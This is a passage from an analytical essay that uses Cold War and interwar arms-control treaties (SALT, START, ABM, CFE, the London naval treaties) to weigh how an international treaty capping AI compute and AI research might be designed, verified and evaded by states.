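Article IV of SALT I's *Interim Agreement* expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace missiles and launchers, provided they followed the rules on heavy missiles and enlarged silos by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. A silo's size was a reasonable stand-in for the size of the missile inside it.

Soviet engineers weakened the link between silo size and missile size. A missile that fires its engines inside the silo needs space around it for the exhaust. Compressed gas pushed the new SS-17 and SS-18 out before their engines fired, so they could fill more of the silo. The United States improved its missiles without changing their size. It had already improved the Minuteman III's guidance, and from 1979 it fitted 300 of the missiles with new warheads of about 335 kilotons, twice the power of the old ones.

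Missiles on mobile launchers fell outside SALT I too. The United States wanted to ban them because limits on them would be hard to verify. According to the Aerospace Corporation history, the Soviet Union answered that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. The American delegation dropped its proposal and declared that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. SALT II's protocol banned their deployment only until the end of 1981.

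### One new type of missile

SALT II limited new designs more directly. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based missile, which had to be a light missile with no more than ten warheads. Under the treaty documents published by the American Presidency Project, a missile was new if it differed from every type tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of several measurements. START I later required larger differences in most of these measurements.

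| Feature | SALT II: a new type if it differed by | START I: a new type if it differed by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages, or solid or liquid fuel | Any change | Any change |
| Weight at launch | More than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
| Length | More than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
| Diameter | More than 5 per cent | 5 per cent or more |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 per cent | 21 per cent or more, if the first stage's length also changed by at least 5 per cent |

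The SALT II negotiators had learned from the dispute over silo dimensions. A missile 5 per cent longer and 5 per cent wider has about 16 per cent more volume (1.05³ = 1.16), but a separate limit on launch weight stopped designers from filling all of it with fuel. After the 25th launch of the one permitted new type, or the last launch before deployment if that came earlier, its measurements could not change by more than 5 per cent. The rules did not limit accuracy or warhead power.

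The Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its new type, then in 1983 began testing the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. Moscow called the SS-25 a modernisation of the SS-13, a 1960s missile, and named it RS-12M to match the older missile's Soviet name, RS-12. The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by far more than 5 per cent, and Soviet officials said the Americans had underestimated the SS-13. Much of the evidence was in telemetry, which the Soviet Union was encrypting. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the SS-25 was among the violations President Ronald Reagan cited when he abandoned SALT II in 1986.

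In the data exchanged for START I, the Soviet Union listed the SS-13 with a throw-weight of 600 kilograms and the SS-25 with 1,000. A 5 per cent tolerance would have allowed 630. The two treaties measured throw-weight slightly differently, but the gap is large enough to support the American charge.

The rule also discouraged a safer kind of missile. A mobile missile with one warhead is hard to destroy and makes a poor first-strike weapon, and START II later tried to push both sides towards single-warhead missiles. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended that the United States build a small missile of this kind, but the ten-warhead MX already counted as the one new type the country was allowed.

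START I allowed new types, and its definition of a new type mainly determined how many warheads a missile counted for. A party could not raise the number counted for an existing type, but a new type could start with a higher one. This gave parties a reason to call a missile new, whereas in 1983 Moscow had wanted its missile to count as an old type. When Russia tested the Yars, a missile with several warheads, in 2007, it called it a new type. American critics said it was the single-warhead Topol-M with extra warheads.

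START I's ceiling on total throw-weight limited some missile improvements without relying on a definition of a "new type". Both sides had seven years to meet the ceiling, according to the treaty text published by the US State Department. Designers could still make missiles more accurate without adding throw-weight.

### The ABM Treaty's ban on development

The ABM Treaty of 1972 went furthest in restricting new types of weapons. Article V barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, which neither country yet knew how to build. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, notes that doubts on both sides about the value of existing defences had made agreement easier.

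Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ABM Treaty's ban on development began when a component left the laboratory for field testing. Satellites and radars could detect field tests but not work inside a laboratory, so a ban on research would have been impossible to check.

In 1983 Reagan began a large research programme on defences in space, including lasers. Two years later his administration announced a new reading of the treaty, under which Article V covered only the interceptors and radars known in 1972. An agreed statement attached to the treaty said that the parties would discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if anyone created them. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the United States could therefore develop and test such systems in space and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy them.

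Smith rejected this reading. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that the ban also covered new technologies. The administration still called its reading legally correct but kept its tests within the older one, and Congress wrote that limit into the budget. The treaty held back tests in space for years while the United States spent about $30 billion on the programme, much of it on research the treaty permitted. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

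### Whether races in quality are safer

Some theorists have thought it a mistake to limit quality at all. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in his 1958 essay *Arms Races* that races in quality are less likely to end in war than races in quantity. A race in numbers takes a growing share of each country's money and manpower, until one government may prefer war to further expense. In a race in quality, rivals replace old weapons instead of adding to them, and each new weapon partly cancels earlier advantages. If Huntington was right, limits on numbers help by pushing rivals to compete on quality instead, and limits on quality may push them back towards the more dangerous race in numbers.

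The British battleship Dreadnought of 1906 shows both the attraction and the weakness of this argument. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany a chance to compete on nearly level terms. But the two countries then raced to build the most dreadnoughts, which shows that a new weapon can start a race in quantity as well as end one.

Better weapons can also make war more tempting, as MIRVs did by giving an advantage to whoever fired first. Huntington had only about a dozen arms races to compare. The main example after he wrote, the Cold War, involved rivals who feared nuclear retaliation, and that fear may explain the peace better than the type of arms race does.

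In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Charles Glaser replaces Huntington's question with whether building more arms is a state's best way to protect itself. If it is, a buildup may be the right policy even when it risks war. A buildup that does not suit the state's circumstances reduces its security and makes war unnecessarily likely. By this test, the danger of a new weapon depends on what it lets each side do, so a treaty might sensibly ban some improvements and encourage others.

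Huntington also judges danger only by the chance of war between the rivals. Advocates of a compute cap fear the AI system itself, whichever country builds it, so a race in quality that never led to war would still produce the outcome they want to prevent.

### A ban on AI research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as compute. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary to keep better algorithms from undoing the cap. Article VIII of their draft covers four kinds of work:

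- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs;
- ways to train across scattered sites or to evade the FLOP limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, which means allowed under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

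The ban on better chips most resembles the naval limits, because inspectors can test a chip's speed much as they could measure a gun. The draft includes this ban partly because efficient chips draw less power, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. The draft would also let the Executive Council limit how many chips the world makes each year.

Algorithms have no such dimensions. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and officials would have to judge each case. In principle a treaty could copy SALT II and forbid any method that cut the compute needed by more than 5 per cent. But the gain from a method depends on the size of the model, as Sanderson and colleagues found when they tested the same techniques on two small models. Negotiators would have to agree on the model, the data and the test before they could apply a 5 per cent limit.

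Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Neither is a close match. The 1946 law kept knowledge from other countries while American laboratories kept improving the bomb. The Asilomar rules were voluntary, and scientists relaxed them within a few years as the risks began to look smaller.

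### Why research is harder to observe than a missile test

A long-range missile test is hard to hide because the missile flies thousands of kilometres and its exhaust is bright enough for satellites to detect. The SALT II negotiators also expected a new type to need up to 25 test launches, which would give a rival many chances to observe it.

A researcher can test a training method on a few chips in an ordinary office, and from outside the test looks like any other computation. Barnett estimates that the experiments that introduced the transformer used 1/250 of the compute at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. The result of such a test is an idea that a researcher can remember or write down, so nobody can dismantle it afterwards.

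Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics, track where they are employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Offering researchers other jobs could also help, as it did after 1994, when an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

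This might expose a large project, because many people would have to keep the secret. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers using common hardware might go unnoticed, especially if they were trying a new approach to AI. A government that wanted to cheat could also choose which researchers foreign officials met. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, but each needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, is stricter, because only a three-quarters majority of its council can stop an inspection.

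Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a new method once it reached a monitored training run. Such runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar one would be evidence of forbidden research. This puts the effective boundary roughly where Smith put it in 1972, at the point where work leaves the laboratory. But researchers can learn a good deal about an algorithm from small experiments, whereas a missile that has never flown is of doubtful value. A state could develop better methods in secret, keep them out of every monitored run, and use them on its existing chips as soon as it left the agreement.

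## Ceilings tied to a place and a date: the CFE Treaty

Unlike the naval and nuclear treaties, which capped what a state owned anywhere in the world, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped only what a state kept in Europe. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. How much each state had to scrap depended on the holdings in Europe that it declared when it signed.

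The CFE Treaty limited only weapons in Europe because its negotiators feared a surprise attack or large-scale offensive there. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and guns in Europe than NATO, and in the preamble the parties said they wanted to remove the capability for such attacks. The negotiators left out Soviet tanks in Siberia because those were a long rail journey from West Germany.

### Zones within zones

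The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) defines the "area of application" as the parties' land territory in Europe between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, including their islands. Within this area, the treaty set equal limits for the two alliances on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact declared 33,191 tanks and NATO 25,091, and each was limited to 20,000. The larger side therefore accepted a much deeper cut than the smaller one, whereas the equal ceiling agreed at Vladivostok was close to the size of the larger force.

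A single total would have let either alliance mass its whole force on the German border. The negotiators therefore drew nested zones around the centre of Europe and gave each zone its own sub-ceiling, a lower limit within the general one. The table shows the limits on tanks in active units.

| Zone | Tanks for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 |
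| The same, plus Britain, France, Italy, Denmark and the western Soviet Union | 10,300 |
| The same, plus Spain, Portugal and the Soviet military districts around Moscow, the Volga and the Urals | 11,800 |
| The flanks, to the north and south of all these | 4,700 |
| Whole area (the 11,800 and the flanks together) | 16,500 |

An alliance could move tanks from the centre to an outer zone but could not build up the centre with tanks from outside. The other 3,500 tanks had to stay in storage sites, each with a fence and no more than three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before taking any out, except for a few items removed for maintenance. An alliance could have at most 550 tanks out at a time and had to return them within 42 days.

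No single state could have more than about a third of the equipment in the area, which for tanks meant 13,300. The members of each alliance divided its total among themselves, and once the total was used up, a member could raise its share only if another lowered its own. States had 40 months to make their cuts, with a quarter due within 16 months and 60 per cent within 28.

### The tanks that went east

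The ceilings applied to equipment in Europe. Each state had to destroy the difference between its ceiling and its holdings there, counted at signature or when the treaty took effect, whichever figure was higher. Moving tanks out after signing therefore did not reduce the number a state had to destroy, but tanks moved out before signing were not counted.

The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 57,300 items withdrawn beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the day the treaty was signed. The holdings and treaty obligations below come from a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists.

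| Soviet equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Europe, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 |
| In Europe, declared November 1990 | 20,694 | 29,348 | 13,828 |
| Moved east of the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| To be scrapped under the treaty | 7,575 | 9,890 | 763 |
| Later pledged for scrapping east of the Urals | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

The effect is clearest for artillery. If the 25,000 guns had still been in Europe, the same ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to scrap more than 25,000 pieces instead of 763. For tanks, the figure would have been about 24,000 instead of 7,575.

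The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a Senate report, attributes the moves partly to cuts Moscow had already decided to make, partly to its agreements to leave Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and partly to a wish to avoid destroying equipment. About half of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and the rest into storage.

The Soviet equipment transfers were also legal, since the treaty had not yet been signed, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had described them in a letter to the American Secretary of State, James Baker, five weeks before the signing. American officials nevertheless told President George Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet declaration. By January 1991, American intelligence had reduced the unexplained gap to 2,000 or 3,000. The transfers had a more lasting effect on inspections, because the number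 of Soviet sites open to routine inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000 when units gave up their equipment.

To satisfy the other parties, the Soviet Union pledged in June 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the equipment in sets that could equip whole military units, which would have made a quick return easier. The pledge was politically but not legally binding, and NATO could check it only by satellite.

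Russia, which inherited the pledge, was slow to carry it out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, General Dmitri Kharchenko said six weeks before the deadline that the work cost too much and that the weather had ruined the equipment anyway. The parties extended the deadline to 2000 and accepted up to 2,300 armoured vehicles as a temporary substitute for tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia did not destroy the last of the 6,000 tanks until June 2003.

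The transfers therefore let the Soviet Union avoid most of the required destruction, though it still suffered most of the military loss. A tank rusting in Siberia was of little use in a surprise attack on Germany, which NATO had wanted to prevent. The weakness was that Moscow could in principle have brought the tank back, which scrapping it would have ruled out.

### The divisions that joined the navy

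The Soviet army also kept some equipment in Europe that it claimed no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. It had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and a new coastal defence force. Together these two forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns. Another 1,701 armoured personnel carriers belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's long-range missiles.

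Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. All 21 other signatories rejected this reading, under which a state could have escaped the ceilings by renaming a unit. Article III counted every listed weapon in the area, with a few exceptions for such things as museum pieces and equipment awaiting export, but none for the navy. A separate declaration agreed by the parties excluded some land-based naval aircraft from the ceilings.

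The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that some Pentagon officials regarded the transfer as "plain old chiseling". In Moscow the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body". Baker said that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate until the matter was settled.

The settlement of 14 June 1991 let the Soviet Union keep the divisions in its navy but required it to offset their weapons. In a legally binding declaration, *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow promised to remove an equal number of other weapons from its European forces, so that its total, including the naval weapons, would fit under its ceilings. It had to destroy or convert, in Europe, half of the tanks and guns it removed. It could withdraw the rest if it destroyed an equal number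 beyond the Urals. Inspectors could visit the naval units only through short-notice "challenge" inspections.

Neither side had to admit that it had misread Article III. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American commentary, says that the drafters invented a phrase, "in the Treaty-limited categories", that avoided saying whether the treaty limited the equipment. It also says that American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators called it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

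However, Moscow could turn 753 of the armoured carriers into uncounted "look-alikes" by removing the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks. The missile forces' 1,701 carriers also stayed outside the ceiling, partly because American officials worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable.

### Why Russia rejected the flank limits

The flank zone covered Norway, Iceland, Greece and part of Turkey on NATO's side, and Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet military districts on the other. Without it, Moscow could have sent the forces it withdrew from central Europe to the borders of Norway or Turkey.

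When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the eight successor states with territory in the treaty area had to share the Soviet limits. At Tashkent in May 1992 they agreed that Russia could have 1,300 tanks in its part of the flanks, only 700 of them in active units. Russia's part consisted of two districts more than a thousand kilometres apart, Leningrad in the north and the North Caucasus in the south. The North Caucasus, once well inside the Soviet Union, was now a border region next to wars in Georgia and Azerbaijan, and from 1994 Russia fought its own war there in Chechnya. The Russian army also had to find room for troops returning from eastern Europe.

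In June 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, asked to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 guns from the flank limits. Only Ukraine, which had a similar complaint, supported him that winter. By the November 1995 deadline, Russia had met its overall limits but not its flank limits.

In the Flank Document of May 1996, the parties removed several regions of Russia and Ukraine from the flank zone, so the old limits applied to a smaller area. They also set new limits on what Russia could keep in the original zone. These details are from Walkling, in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

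| Russia's limits in the original flank zone | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in 1992 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| From May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| From May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

The last row is higher than the first by 500 tanks, 2,320 armoured vehicles and 720 guns, which is very close to what Grachev had requested in 1993. Russia got these increases by exceeding the limits until the others gave way. NATO governments could reply that some of the complaint was fair. In his message to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), President Bill Clinton called limits on where a state may keep weapons within its own territory "unique to CFE".

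Part of the burden fell on Russia's neighbours. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine feared that Moscow would use the agreement to justify keeping troops on their soil. In the Senate hearing, Joseph Biden asked the Clinton administration, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?"

### The adapted treaty and the end

The larger problem was that the treaty still divided Europe into two groups, one of which had dissolved. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted toward the limits of the old Warsaw Pact.

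In Istanbul that November, the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty that dropped the two groups. The White House's *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999) explains that each state would have a national ceiling on its own equipment, and each state with territory in the area would also have a territorial ceiling on all equipment there, including other states'. A Russian tank in Moldova would count against both Russia's national ceiling and Moldova's territorial one. Foreign forces would need the host state's consent. States could exceed a territorial ceiling temporarily for exercises or in a crisis.

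The adapted treaty never took effect. Russia had agreed in the Istanbul Final Act to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until it did. Moscow ratified and argued that the withdrawals had no direct relevance to the treaty. NATO had a strong case on substance, because one of the new treaty's main guarantees would have been that foreign troops needed the host country's consent. But the parties had also promised in the Final Act to move quickly towards ratification, so each side could accuse the other of breaking a promise.

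On 14 July 2007 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the treaty from 12 December. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) lists the official reasons, which included NATO's expansion, American forces in Bulgaria and Romania, the delay in ratification and the absence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the treaty. These three states had joined NATO in 2004, and the treaty did not limit what the alliance could station there. Many observers also saw the suspension as a response to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, though Russian officials denied it.

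Hollis doubts that the decree had a sound legal basis, because the treaty provided for withdrawal on 150 days' notice but not for suspension. Suspension ended Russia's inspections and data exchanges but allowed it to return later. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023) and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine.

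NATO's members suspended the treaty from 7 December "for as long as necessary". The United States cited a fundamental change of circumstances as its justification. *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023) reports that each ally could still choose to comply with parts of the treaty, such as data exchanges. Over its life, the treaty had removed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment.

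### Chips outside the boundary

A compute cap could fail in the same way if it covered only some territory. The CFE boundary was useful because a tank had to travel back from Siberia before it could fight in Europe, and satellites might see it on the way. A model trained in a third country outside the cap can be sent home as a file within hours, so a rival would have no warning.

Chinese developers already rent chips in other countries, so a cap on chips would need a rule for chips rented abroad. They could be counted twice, as under the adapted CFE treaty. If a Chinese company rented 20,000 chips in Malaysia, they could count toward China's national ceiling, because a Chinese developer uses them, and toward Malaysia's territorial ceiling, because they are there. The developer would gain no extra allowance by going abroad, and Malaysia's ceiling would limit how many surplus chips other countries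 could place there. Malaysia would have to know who was renting the chips, much as a host state had to consent to foreign troops.

A regional compute cap would work only if Malaysia joined. The Baltic states, which were outside the CFE Treaty, showed how a few absent countries can undermine a regional ceiling, even though nobody had massed tanks there by 2007. Data centres would be more likely than tanks to go where the cap did not apply, since their owners look for cheap power and favourable rules. A cap on each training run would have the same gap, because someone would still have to inspect data centres in countries that had not signed.

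A government could also relabel chips, as the Soviet army did with its divisions, by assigning them to its armed forces or to an agency it considered exempt. The safest counting rule would follow Article III and cover every chip above a certain speed, whoever holds it. If a government refused to apply this rule to its military chips, a fallback modeled on the 1991 settlement could let the chips keep their label, provided the government gave up an equal amount of computing power elsewhere and allowed some inspection.

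### Rushes before a start date

The CFE negotiations lasted 20 months, and the parties began applying the treaty another 20 months after signing it. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both drafts, in about seven hours. In 20 months they could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, two thousand times that limit.

Because Scher and colleagues exempt existing models, a model finished the day before the start date would be legal. Their limit on later post-training would also give developers a reason to finish post-training early. A rush to train would be worse than the Soviet transfers, which moved weapons away from where they were dangerous, because it would produce the systems the cap is meant to prevent.

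A ceiling could push a government to declare either less or more, depending on how it is set. The Soviet Union wanted to declare fewer tanks because its ceiling was fixed and it had to scrap everything above it. Under a freeze, where existing stock sets the ceiling, a government would want to declare as many chips as possible and would buy more before the count. Chips moved out of sight might also stay useful longer than tanks left in the snow, especially if the agreement stopped anyone from making faster ones.

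Negotiators could make the limit apply from a date before the treaty is signed. The Washington powers dated their halt on new battleships from the day the conference opened, nearly three months before they signed. A compute agreement could likewise prohibit models trained above the limit after the talks were announced. Inspectors would need logs they could trust, because a developer could claim that a run had ended before the cutoff, whereas everyone could see a battleship under construction. Miotti's ban also covers existing models, so developers would have no reason to rush to finish training first.

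### Limits on a site or a region

The CFE zones kept tanks away from the places where they could start a war. Chips don't need to be near a front line to be used, so there is less reason to limit how many a country puts in one region. A limit on each site, like the one Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored clusters, makes more sense, though developers could evade it by linking sites over a network.

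The CFE's storage rules may transfer to chips better than its zones. Governments could keep surplus chips switched off in fenced sites, with inspectors at the gates and long notice required before removal. The safeguard would depend mainly on the notice period, because 10,000 H100s, once connected, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A rule like the CFE's, which allowed 550 tanks to leave storage at once, would therefore be too generous for chips.

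The flank dispute is a reason to be cautious about regional limits. Russia resented the limits on where it could put weapons on its own land more than the overall ceilings, which it met on time. Governments choose sites for data centres by the supply of power, water and land, and all three can change faster than borders did after 1990. If a regional limit were based on the current map of data centres, one party would probably soon have a reasonable complaint, and the others would have to choose between redrawing the map and tolerating a breach.

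## Raising and lowering ceilings after signature

After signing a treaty, the parties may want a higher ceiling because other countries have begun to arm, or a lower one because both sides want fewer weapons than they first agreed to keep. The naval powers included escalator clauses, which let a party exceed a ceiling if a stated event occurred. The United States and Russia made a series of agreements, each with a lower ceiling than the last. A compute cap would mostly need to move down, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same amount of compute.

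### Article 21 of the 1930 treaty

France and Italy could not settle their rivalry at London in 1930, so the ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. Britain was therefore limiting its fleet while France and Italy remained free to build. According to the New Zealand Herald's editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three powers added Article 21 as an afterthought to cover this risk.

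In the text reproduced by NavWeaps, a party could invoke the article if it believed that new construction by an outside power had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two parties which categories it would increase, by how much and why, but did not need their consent. They could then increase the same categories proportionately. The article set no waiting period and no maximum.

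Britain first used Article 21 in July 1936, to avoid scrapping old ships. Most of its destroyers dated from 1917 to 1919. The New Zealand Herald counted 117 that reached the end of their prescribed lives between 1933 and 1935, with only 27 new ones due to replace them, while other European powers had begun or planned more than 70 submarines. Britain had to dispose of its surplus by 31 December 1936, when the ceilings took full effect and the treaty expired. It would have preferred a friendly arrangement, but the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* that a formal use of Article 21 would be better, and reserved the right to keep extra American destroyers in return.

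Britain gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its ceiling of 150,000 tons. The United States, "very reluctantly", claimed the same. Japan's destroyer ceiling was about 70 per cent of theirs, so its proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. The Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936) reports that Japan had too few old destroyers to fill that share. Japan proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and make up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of old submarines.

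The United States objected because Article 21 allowed the other parties to respond only in the category that the first party had named. Submarines were also the only category in which Japan already had the same ceiling as the other two, and the extra tonnage would have put Japan 30 per cent above them. Papers Past's *Japanese Navy*, a newspaper report from that September, noted that Britain had no surplus submarines to set against Japan's. The British Foreign Office was calmer, and one of its senior officials told the American ambassador that the practical consequences were not very alarming, according to the telegram *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*.

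The two governments found a legal way round the problem. In *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, two American diplomats record telling the Japanese embassy that Japan could be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided that it invoked Article 21 itself. Japan did so on 28 December 1936, three days before the treaty expired. It had told the Americans that it needed the submarines for national defence in the present international situation. It named no foreign ships, although the article could be invoked only in response to new building by an outside power. Britain also kept five old light cruisers, and Japan answered by keeping one, the Tsushima.

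All these notices kept old ships from being scrapped, and none added a new ship. But a clause written with French and Italian shipbuilding in mind had led to a dispute between Japan and the United States within six months. The New Zealand Herald described it as a legitimate safeguard that had become "an instrument of disquiet".

### The clauses of 1936

The second London treaty replaced the single escalator clause with several, each with its own trigger. The table is based on the treaty text reproduced by NavWeaps.

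| Article | Trigger | What a party could then do | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power fails to accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Mount 16-inch guns on battleships | None |
| 6 | Cruiser building by any power, including another party, affects its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons instead of 8,000 | None beyond the usual four months' notice of a new ship |
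| 25 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns as far as its security requires | Three months, for consultation |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects its security | Change the building programme it had announced for the year, but not exceed the limits | Three months, for consultation |

Article 24 also let a party at war suspend its obligations. Under Article 26, a party could not cite another party's building within the limits as a change of circumstances.

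The gun clause was the simplest. It contained both limits, 14 and 16 inches, and a date, so nobody had to negotiate again or prove anything. Early in 1937 Britain urged Japan to accept 14 inches, saying that the other main naval powers had done so. Hansard (1937), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that Japan refused on 27 March, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

The change hurt Britain most. Britain had already begun building the first two battleships of the King George V class with 14-inch guns, and could not redesign them without a long delay. The United States, which started later, switched its North Carolina class from 14-inch to 16-inch guns. A conditional limit like this penalises whoever builds first on the assumption that it will hold.

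### Japan's silence and the 1938 protocol

By the end of 1937 the other powers were hearing reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans. According to a chronology on ibiblio, Britain warned in its note that without assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic".

Japan refused a week later. In its reply, printed in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, it denied that silence implied guilt and objected to being held to a treaty it had not signed. Japan would discuss limits on ships' size and guns only if limits on total numbers came first. Its officials also argued that a weaker navy could not safely disclose its plans.

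The Japanese ambassador in London privately asked what assurances would satisfy the three powers. The American diplomat Herschel Johnson reports the British answer in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would have to state that it was not building ships outside the treaty limits and did not intend to, give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and warn the others before departing from them. The figures could stay secret. The British expected little from the inquiry, and it led to nothing.

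This left the three powers with a legal difficulty, because Article 25 allowed departures only if an outside power had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of this. He thought Japan's refusal to give information was itself a threat to American security. France could not confirm the reports either, and feared that the first departure would release other European navies from their limits. It announced it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

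Britain and the United States invoked the clause anyway at the end of March. Papers Past's *Naval Force* reports Britain's reasoning that the reports had to be substantially correct because Japan had declined to deny them. They were correct, as Japan had begun building the giant battleship Yamato the previous November. But the two powers had relied on Japan's silence, and the same reasoning would have led them to escalate against a country that stayed silent only to hide its weakness.

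The three-month wait had some effect. In early March Hull wanted no new upper limit at all, but the British persuaded him to accept one. In May he told them in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that 45,000 tons was the lowest limit the United States would accept, and that otherwise each power should have complete freedom. On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the 16-inch gun limit unchanged.

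Duff Cooper, the British navy minister, told Parliament that the new ceiling was higher than Britain wanted (Hansard, 1938). Britain therefore announced that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped that other European navies would follow. Germany signed a matching protocol the same day, the Soviet Union did so in July (Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy*, 1938), and Italy joined in December.

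### Whether the escalators saved the treaties

Article 21 was probably most useful before anyone invoked it. Britain had little reason in 1930 to accept ceilings on its smaller ships when France and Italy were not bound by similar ones, and the clause made signing less risky. By the time the powers invoked it, the treaty had only months left.

The 1936 clauses kept the second treaty in force longer but restored little restraint. Article 25 let Britain and the United States exceed 35,000 tons in response to larger Japanese ships without denouncing the treaty. They kept a common limit and the exchange of information, since a party that escalated still had to send the others a ship's details before laying the keel. But the new limit was so high that it restrained few designers. The United States planned its Iowa class at 45,000 tons, and Britain began two ships under its own limit in 1939 but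 never finished them. Germany's signature meant little, as the Bismarck already exceeded the old limit.

The clauses therefore eased the end of the naval treaties but did not cause it. Japan had decided in 1934 to leave, and no wording would have kept the others at their old limits once Japan started building beyond them. Britain suspended the 1936 treaty under Article 24 when war broke out in September 1939, and the United States did so a month later.

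### The START sequence

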